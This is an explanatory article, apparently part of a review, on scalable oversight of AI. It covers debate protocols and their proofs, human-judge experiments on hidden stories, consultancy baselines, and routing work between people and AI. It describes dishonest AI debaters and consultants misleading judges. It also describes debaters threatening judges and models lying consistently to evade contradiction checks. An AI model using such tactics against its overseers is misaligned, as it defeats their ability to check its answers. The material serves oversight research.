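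Alice now has to bet against one of these estimates. Suppose she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, and the judge can check that range immediately. She would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points the other time. On average she would gain nothing, and she could do better only if she knew where the factor was.

The proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose estimates she can hardly tell apart from the truth on average, and who does not need vastly more computing power than she does. It constructs this Bob by starting from even odds and correcting his estimates wherever Alice could detect an error. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds such a Bob.

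The bound on the computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims but about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only when Alice splits her claims into a few sub-claims per round.

 Because the exponent is three times the number of sub-claims, an argument with 99 of them would give a factor of about 10⁸⁹.

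The other condition concerns honest provers. Suppose Alice makes a correct argument that depends on 100 sub-claims, all of them true. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice earns very little by betting against it, but if one sub-claim were false, as Bob says, her argument would be wrong. The honest Bob used the same strategy against the obfuscated argument.

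Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. They call a decomposition ρ-stable if small errors in the sub-claims have a limited effect on the conclusion:

if each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing

The argument with 100 sub-claims has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to fail. Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can have a much lower ρ. For example, if two-thirds of a drug's studies find that it works, a few bad studies do not change the majority result, and ρ is 4.

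A dishonest Alice loses on average whether or not her argument is stable. An honest Alice who knows only unstable arguments for her answer also loses, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this to keep the protocol safe. The protocol stops debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments, but it does not solve the original problem of telling those arguments apart from correct ones that are equally unstable. Many of the physics arguments were long chains in which one wrong step ruins the conclusion, so they would probably fail the protocol's stability test.

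The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who joined as co-authors after that version found and corrected the error.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the difference in reward can be small. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of sub-claims, an honest Alice is guaranteed an expected reward of only 1/256 of a point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise experimenters to give the two debaters different jobs, to ask for explicit probabilities, and to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

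### Rejecting fragile arguments

The 2026 paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Bob checks whether Alice's argument is too fragile, and if it is not, he picks one of her sub-claims at random. He does not estimate any probabilities.

Suppose the agent's wage study relies on a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption should be rejected, at most 49 papers are sound and support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or just over one in four, of picking one that she is wrong about.

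If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have a one in 50 chance of finding it. Under the protocol, Alice loses immediately if she makes a claim that one mistake could overturn.

Fractional block sensitivity measures fragility, and is the same as ρ in the stability condition. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each paper needs a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or slightly under 4. With 50 supporting papers, one error is enough, so each paper needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

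Bob then picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, his chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. With a limit of 4, Alice must claim at least 66 supporting papers. If the true number were 60, she would be right about the assumption but could not defend it with this argument.

A judge may also be unable to decide whether a single paper is sound, so Alice has to split that claim too. Suppose there are three levels, each with 99 sub-claims and a sensitivity of 4. Bob's chance of following a false claim through all three levels is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. If he does, the judge can catch Alice by answering one small question.

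One run will usually miss the lie, so the debaters repeat the process. After 191 runs, the chance of catching Alice at least once is 1 − (63/64)¹⁹¹, or about 95%. By then the judge has answered 191 questions, while the full tree has 99³, or 970,299, sub-claims at its lowest level.

The saving disappears if every sub-claim has to be true. A chain of four steps has a sensitivity of 4, and three levels of such chains contain only 64 final steps. Checking all 64 would take less work than 191 random checks and would certainly find the mistake.

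Where the protocol applies, it gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. The guarantee holds for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

### The effect of mistakes by judges

Neither paper reports testing its protocol with people, and both proofs assume that the judge's answers are correct. One can roughly estimate how incorrect answers would affect the 2026 protocol.

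*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* does not specify how to combine the runs, but the calculation works only if one lost run is enough to expose Alice. This rule is safe with a perfect judge, because an honest Alice never loses a run. A majority vote would not expose a dishonest Alice, who may win 63 runs out of 64.

The figures in this example are not from the paper. Suppose Alice is honest, but judges get 2% of the final questions wrong, independently of one another. The chance that she gets through all 191 runs without a mistaken verdict is 0.98¹⁹¹, or about 2%, so the protocol would wrongly label her dishonest about 98% of the time.

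Asking more people can solve this, provided that their mistakes are independent.

| Who answers each final question | Chance of a false alarm in 191 runs |
|---|---|
| One judge, wrong 2% of the time | 98% |
| Majority of three judges with independent errors | 20% |
| Majority of five judges with independent errors | 1.5% |
| Majority of five judges who are all wrong on the same 2% of questions | 98% |

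With five judges per question, 955 human answers would be enough to bring the false alarms down to 1.5%.

Another solution is to count lost runs and condemn Alice only if there are too many. With a 2% error rate, an honest Alice loses 2% of her runs, and a dishonest one loses at least 3.5%. About 1,300 runs would be enough to distinguish these rates, with roughly a 5% risk of error either way. This works only if the experimenters know the error rate accurately. If judges were really wrong 3.5% of the time, an honest Alice would lose as many runs as a dishonest one might at the assumed 2% rate.

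Systematic errors can also protect a dishonest Alice. If she learns which false claims people tend to believe, she can build her argument so that her lies rest on those claims. Even if Bob picks out the false sub-claim every time, the judge will still accept it. Repeating the debate would only produce more wrong verdicts in her favour.

Barnes raised a related worry with Filan in 2021. Her team had assumed judges would follow their instructions, but a debater might persuade them not to, for example by threatening them with terrible suffering if they chose the other answer. A judge who gives in to such a threat makes an error unrelated to the question's difficulty.

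### Why further progress depends on data about people

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves a lower bound on the number of human answers that any protocol of this kind needs. If every split in Alice's argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there are d levels, and all the final questions are different, then a protocol that is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ answers. In the example with three levels and a sensitivity of 4, a protocol that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 answers. The 191 runs are about three times this minimum, so no protocol of this kind could reduce the number by much more than a factor of three.

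The count includes both the answers people give and those Bob predicts for himself. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one answer from the judge, but the bound still applies because the debaters have to do the rest of the work.

The proof compares two hypothetical groups of people whose answers lead to opposite conclusions but differ on only a few of the final questions. Anyone who asks too few questions will probably miss all of those and so be unable to tell the groups apart. The proof requires that people's answers to any set of questions can be changed without changing their other answers.

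Real people's answers are probably more connected than the lower bound assumes. Someone who overlooks missing data in one wage study may well overlook it in the next. If experiments showed which answers go together, a protocol could use the answer to one question as evidence about many others, and the lower bound would no longer apply in its present form. The same data would show which mistakes judges share, and so when adding judges would not help.

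The paper considers it implausible that theorists could fully open the black box of human judgement, as proofs like Shamir's would require, but leaves open whether a weaker assumption about people would be enough.

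## Debates about stories the judge has not read

The physics debates exposed loopholes but produced no accuracy figures. Researchers at New York University later measured accuracy by holding debates about stories. They took their questions from QuALITY, the collection that Bowman and colleagues also used, and paired each correct answer with one tempting wrong answer. QuALITY suits debates because readers with plenty of time agree on the answers, while people who skim the story often get them wrong. Most of the stories are old science fiction, so judges are unlikely to know them.

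### Arguments for readers in a hurry

The first experiment tested whether written arguments help people who have too little time to read a story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for one of the two answers. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story. When a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, so writers had good reason to mislead.

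The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had misled hurried readers and that careful readers had found the most tempting. On these questions, the extracts raised judges' accuracy from 68.0% with the story alone to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not improve it further (71.7%). In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

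The writers had worked independently, so neither argument pointed out the flaws in the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of rebuttals. This time the 16 judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group, and they had up to five minutes per judgement. After the rebuttals, judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly and 20.7% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. With only the extracts, they answered 74.8% correctly and 17.5% wrongly. The researchers then changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers became rarer, but they were about as common with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%).

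None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a small benefit. Poor writing does not obviously explain the result, since two readers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

### Debate students and a hidden story

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters chose to quote. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student.

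Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then they took turns. Each turn had up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, could put questions to the debaters, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

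Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without the small penalty for extra rounds, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1. A judge who is 90% sure scores −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so a judge who exaggerates their confidence risks a much lower score.

In the consultancies, the single advocate had twice as much space per turn as each debater. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). These numbers give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about zero to 21 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because the team introduced consultancy several months after the debates began. After adjusting for differences between judges, the result was only just significant (p = 0.049).

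Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and showed the judge only 3.5% of the story. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant that an opponent could have quoted. Mistakes in debates more often came from poor play. In 46% of them the honest debater left out important evidence, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before anyone could answer a lie.

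Judges who were at least 95% sure at the end of a debate were right only 88% of the time. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman, a co-author, called the results "somewhat reassuring and also somewhat worrying". After months of practice and feedback, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

The team also replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 and found no advantage for debate. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

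### More persuasive AI debaters

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model that could not see the story picked the most convincing one. Debates lasted three rounds, and software marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers selected 21 human judges from 30 recruits, based on how well the recruits agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

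In the main test, human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, was right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy. People who saw neither the story nor the arguments scored 60%, but they answered a separate set of 24 questions, so this is only a rough comparison. For human judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). However, the 953 verdicts came from 21 people, who judged the same questions, so they carry less information than 953 independent verdicts would.

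Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges become more or less accurate as debaters become more persuasive. They ranked 20 AI debaters by Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, in a tournament with a model as judge. A debater rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their debates. When two copies of the same debater faced each other, the model judge was more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. Greater skill helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side.

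In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. Michael later pointed out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that this judge was too easy to exploit, because it accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. The decline may therefore be due more to that judge than to consultancy itself.

The evidence from people is more limited. In a separate experiment with 519 verdicts, human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. But they were almost equally accurate with both, although the debaters' ratings implied that Claude 2.1 should win 69% of debates against GPT-3.5. Khan and colleagues infer that people and models differ in what persuades them.

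### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the judge could see of the story | Comparison | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | All of it, for 90 seconds | Extracts with arguments, against extracts alone | 71.7 against 73.3 (about half the questions) |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | All of it, for up to five minutes | Extracts with arguments and rebuttals, against extracts alone | 72.2 against 74.8 |
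| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | Debate against consultancy | 84 against 74 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Quotations only | Debate against consultancy | 88 against 78 |

In their two experiments, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has good extracts from both sides. The two later experiments tested whether two opponents are better than one advocate, and the second debater adds evidence as well as arguments. Both results could be right if debate helps mainly because each side quotes what the other would leave out.

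An experiment by Khan and colleagues fits this explanation. A model judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Free argument mainly helped the side that was wrong. Researchers could test this on people by showing some judges a full debate and others only its quotations.

Access to the story probably mattered too. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges in 2022 studied the debaters' arguments less closely because they could search the story themselves. They also credited the judge's questions and the open-ended length of their own debates, which meant that a debater always had to expect another rebuttal. Khan and colleagues' results count against these last two explanations. Their debates always ended after three rounds, and their human judges were no more accurate when they could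 ask questions. But those debaters were AI systems, and people may give more useful answers.

Debaters' skill helps to explain why AI debate failed in 2023 and worked in 2024. In 2023, GPT-4 quoted too little to debate well. It also lied badly as a consultant, which made consultancy look safer than it was. Skill does not explain the 2022 results, because the arguments were good that year and still did not help.

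### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and nobody would deploy an adviser like that. If the consultant were usually right, consultancy would do better, and debate might no longer beat it.

The figures for human consultants show how much this matters. Judges were right about 60% of the time when the consultant was lying. Since their overall accuracy was 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If a consultant argues for the right answer in a share q of cases, the judge's accuracy is roughly:

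accuracy = 88% × q + 60% × (1 − q)

This reaches debate's 84% when q is about 86%. If the consultant is right more often than that, judges would do better in consultancy than in debate, even if they became no more trusting. Accepting an honest model's answer would also have worked well. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it could read the story, more than people achieved by judging its debates.

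The objection therefore holds for average accuracy in ordinary use. But oversight is meant to catch the cases in which the AI is wrong, and in those cases the accuracies to compare are 60% and 84%.

The important quantity for training is how much more reward an AI system gets for being honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that researchers should measure this directly, by subtracting the score an AI gets for defending a false answer from the score it gets for defending a true one. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the honest side in Michael and colleagues' debates scored 0.84 on average and the dishonest side 0.16, a difference of 0.68. Honest consultants scored about 0.88 and dishonest ones 0.40, a difference of 0.48. These differences do not depend on how often the consultant lies, so debate still does better than consultancy on this measure.

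Fabien Roger proposed a different baseline in the 2024 post *Open consultancy*, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend and is trained to be as convincing as possible. On the averages above, the consultant should defend the correct answer, because that convinces the judge 88% of the time, compared with 40% for a wrong answer. Judges would then be right in about 88% of cases, slightly more than with debate.

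But a consultant can choose differently for each question, and would lie wherever the lie is more convincing. In a reply to Roger, Khan gave the example of arguments about whether the square root of 3 is rational. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument for either answer if it were the only one they saw, whereas a debate forces the judge to compare the two. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the AI chose its side, model judges reached fewer wrong verdicts in debate than in consultancy.

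Another baseline gives the judge a separate consultancy for each answer, so the judge hears a case for both, but neither side replies to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this double consultancy. With only one round, it looks exactly like a debate to the judge. Even so, a model judge was more accurate with models trained to win debates than with models trained as consultants. Training against an opponent apparently changed how the models argued, an effect that experiments with untrained debaters cannot detect.

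### What a hidden story leaves out

The story experiments closely resemble the problem a supervisor faces when an AI agent leaves a record of its work that is much too long for anyone to read. The supervisor then depends on others to find the passages that matter. For example, the official with the wage study could have one system search thousands of lines of code for the line that dropped people without a recorded wage, and another look for evidence in the study's favour.

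These debates are much weaker evidence about work that the supervisor can read but not understand. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from debate when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not generally help a GPT-4 judge with exam questions, and they did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge. The judges in these tests were models, and the debaters often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer, so it is still unclear how human judges would do.

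Verified quotations also make the judge's task unusually easy. Without them, as Khan and colleagues note, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. In the wage study, a debater could use a quotation to prove that the code drops certain people, but not that dropping them distorts the estimate. The obfuscated arguments in the physics debates were similarly hard to judge because no single line showed whether they were correct. Michael and colleagues did not find such arguments a significant problem, but their questions gave debaters little need for long chains of reasoning.

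*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post on debates about code and logic, recommends checking whether judges use a critique "as an opportunity to verify rather than as testimony". A judge can use a quotation from a story to verify a claim, but a layperson can often treat an expert's claim about statistics only as testimony.

In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge also began with almost no opinion, giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. People who supervise real work usually have expectations about it that a debater can exploit. The length of a story is another limit. Bowman observed that in a long enough debate, the debaters would end up quoting the whole story, and the judge could read it and ignore them. This was one reason his group created GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that scientists from other fields usually get wrong even with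 time to search the web.

The AI debaters in these experiments are now several generations old, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest. Later work on QuALITY has mostly used models as judges. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small replication with 40 questions, Fleming found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate and an average of 65% of the time with a consultant (97.5% when the consultant was honest and 32.5% when it was dishonest). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also includes QuALITY debates between models of different strengths.

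The human follow-up by Carro and colleagues hid no text from the judges, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. With a consultant, the judges' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Debate raised accuracy to 57.6%, still far below the 84% and 88% in the story experiments. This gap cannot be attributed to the missing quotations alone, because the questions, the judges' prior beliefs and the length of the debates also differed.

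## One assistant, compared with simply trusting it

Most real assistants are right far more often than the consultants in the story experiments, so the deference baseline, which is the accuracy of someone who accepts every answer the model gives, is much higher. With such an assistant, a protocol is worth using only if the person using it is more accurate than they would be working alone and also more accurate than the deference baseline. Many experiments report only the comparison with working alone, which is much easier to pass.

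*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The combination did better than the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Most of the AI systems were simple classifiers that predate current language models, and results varied widely between experiments.

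There are exceptions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing default judgments, which courts issue against defendants who do not respond to a lawsuit. The assistant alone beat unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement they checked, but reviewers who used it generally did better still. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some.

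### Questioning a chatbot

In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who used the chatbot scored about ten percentage points above the chatbot alone on both the MMLU exam questions and the QuALITY stories, and further above their own unassisted accuracy. Each person answered only 100 questions in each condition, while the chatbot's score came from the full collections. A random sample of 100 questions can easily be a few points easier or harder than the whole, so the size of the advantage over the chatbot is uncertain.

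The participants worked out their own ways of questioning the chatbot. On MMLU they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before mentioning the question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Others asked it about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether its answers were consistent. On QuALITY they asked for a quotation and then searched the story for it.

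Bowman and colleagues suggested that such techniques contributed to the gains. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues re-examined the transcripts for *Confirmation bias*, they found that people whose final answer on MMLU was right had sent the chatbot fewer messages on average (4.5) than people whose final answer was wrong (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. A second data set, collected with a stronger model, showed the same pattern.

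Recchia and colleagues infer that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could explain their scores even if they detected none of the chatbot's errors. MMLU questions have four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the others will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If they take the chatbot's answer instead of guessing, and it is right on 57% of the questions they do not know, they will score about 75%, as the participants did with its help.

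The transcripts do not prove that people did this, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The explanation does not fit QuALITY, where nobody had time to read the story and message counts were unrelated to accuracy. The ability to look up a quotation is a more likely cause there.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the experimenters chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them.

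In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. They gave a first guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read two arguments written by a model, one for each option, which amounts to a single-round debate.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, knowing only that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI systems. Half of them also received about six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For one Lojban sentence, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

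| Percentage of correct answers | Chat experiment | Web research experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 55 | 73 (a separate group of ten, with web research) |
| People with the model | 69 | 74 |
| People with the model and extra help | 73 (arguments for both options) | 73 (suggested research questions) |
| Accepting every answer from the model | 75 | 75 |

Neither kind of extra help significantly improved overall performance, and no group did better than it would have by simply trusting the model. In the chat experiment, people who did not see the two arguments did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003).

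In the chat experiment, people corrected fewer of the model's errors than they introduced. Each person faced one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and people got 72 of these 192 cases right. But they also gave wrong answers to roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had simply changed its answer during the chat. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that lies consistently.

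Reading both arguments did improve people's accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong (p < 0.001), but the researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. The suggested research questions had no such effect. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

The most worrying result is that doing research made participants surer, on average, of GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They gave a probability before seeing the answer, after seeing it, and again after their research. The same effect appeared in a second wave of 39 people, who earned a $15 bonus for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In their notes, participants described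 looking for something that contradicted the AI, not finding it, and taking that as support. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find an error. Suppose a person starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer. If 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time, finding nothing should make them 94% sure. If it would expose one only 20% of the time, they should be 79% sure. Someone who doesn't understand contract law may be unable to tell which kind of search they have done. Their confidence may therefore be rising both because they misjudge their own research and because they prefer to agree with the AI, and this experiment can't separate the two.

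Results from the ten people who used only the web hint that seeing an AI answer first can lower accuracy. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. But two others scored 50% and 58%, and ten people are too few to support a conclusion.

Recchia and colleagues make three recommendations for later tests:

- Researchers should check whether a protocol still works when judges are biased. One way is to show them the model's usual answer first, since real overseers will often know or guess what the model thinks. Judges can also bring biases of their own, such as beliefs about politics or health.
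- They should compare the protocol with simply accepting the model's answers.
- They should test whether its performance holds up as questions get harder and models become more capable.

They also stress that their own results cover only simple protocols, two-option questions, and judges without expertise. They did not test debates with several rounds.

### Evidence without a verdict

If an AI's answer biases the people checking it, one remedy is to show them what the AI found but not what it concluded. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether single sentences from the chatbot Gemini were factually accurate, a task that developers need people to do. Specially trained raters had already supplied the ground truth for 1,918 sentences.

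The AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. They compared ten groups of about 72 raters. One group had no help, and the others each saw a different part of the assistant's output. The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident.

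| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right (%) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 (calculated from the other figures) | 69.8 |

Only the search results and quotations raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but made raters much less accurate when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call it over-reliance when raters do worse on the AI's mistakes with help than without it. Raters also over-relied on a verdict shown with a confidence score. A verdict on its own also lowered their accuracy on the AI's mistakes, though not significantly.

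One group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This resembles a one-round debate. Raters did not over-rely on the assistant, but they were no more accurate than without help (64.9%). They had twice as much to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some ignored all of it. The researchers had not trained the assistant to argue for both sides, so this is weak evidence about debate.

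Other experiments confirm that showing raters candidate answers is risky. Shi and colleagues asked raters to judge plans made by AI agents. Committees without help recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. The figure fell to 81.2% when committees saw candidate answers with reasons, and to 84.9% when a model had filled in parts of the task. Showing several candidates did not solve the problem. On a test of whether a model was lying, raters who chose from a list of candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time when the model's top candidate was wrong, even though they did not know which candidate that was.

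When the same pool of raters returned with more practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped them significantly on the hard sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now lowered their overall accuracy (p = 0.004). An experiment that tests assistance only on beginners may therefore overstate how much it helps professional raters.

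### Routing by confidence

With routing by confidence, the AI decides the cases it is sure about and people decide the rest, so a person doesn't have to review every answer. Jain and colleagues' AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Giving those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters also had search results and quotations.

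The quotations did not account for all of the last two percentage points. The experiment was open to people who had taken part before, so some raters had more practice. In the later round, routing to practised raters who had no help reached 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to make routing look slightly better than it would on new sentences.

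Two invented examples show what routing requires. In both, an AI judges 1,000 claims and gets 870 right, while people get 790 right. The AI is confident about 800 claims and unsure about the other 200.

| Correct answers | AI confident (800 claims) | AI unsure (200 claims) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful confidence: AI | 760 | 110 | 870 |
| Useful confidence: people | 640 | 150 | 790 |
| Useful confidence: routing | 760 | 150 | **910** |
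| Useless confidence: AI | 696 | 174 | 870 |
| Useless confidence: people | 632 | 158 | 790 |
| Useless confidence: routing | 696 | 158 | **854** |

When the AI's confidence is useful, its errors are concentrated among the claims it is unsure about, and people do better than the AI on those claims. But if the AI is right 87% of the time whether it is sure or not, people do worse than the AI on any group of claims it hands over, so no confidence cut-off can beat the AI alone. This holds even if people know the right answer to many of the claims the AI gets wrong, because nobody can tell which claims those are.

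Shi and colleagues separate these two requirements with a formula. Let Ω be the share of cases in which people are right and the AI is wrong, and R the share in which the AI is right and people are wrong. A perfect router, which always picks a right answer if there is one, has an accuracy of:

accuracy of a perfect router = accuracy of the AI + Ω

A perfect router beats the better single source by Ω or R, whichever is smaller. If people are never right where the AI is wrong, Ω is zero and even a perfect router adds nothing. In their data, Ω was 12.7% and R was 15.5%, so a perfect router would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and rater group, the best real router for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better single source.

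Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, got a similar result with GPT-5-mini. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain far too small for their experiment to distinguish from chance. In 8.9% of cases, people were right and the model was wrong, but confidence was a poor guide to which cases these were. On tests of detecting deception, confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

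That failure is serious for safety, because deception is one of the things overseers most need to catch. Breaking the task into parts did not help either. When Xu and colleagues had the model divide up a suspicious conversation, it produced subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and none about whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively. In one test, however, people spotted warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. A router that used the type of case as well as confidence might exploit this difference. So far, a content-based router that Shi and colleagues tried has caught more of the model's errors but also overruled more of its correct answers.

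### Whether people will still add accuracy

As models improve, they make fewer errors for people to correct. If an AI is right 99% of the time, even a perfect router can add only one percentage point. Existing experiments probably overstate the room for improvement in ordinary work, because researchers select tasks that models find hard. Shi and colleagues considered only data sets on which their screening model scored below 70%, and Xu and colleagues excluded one data set from their routing tests because the model had reached 98.3% on it.

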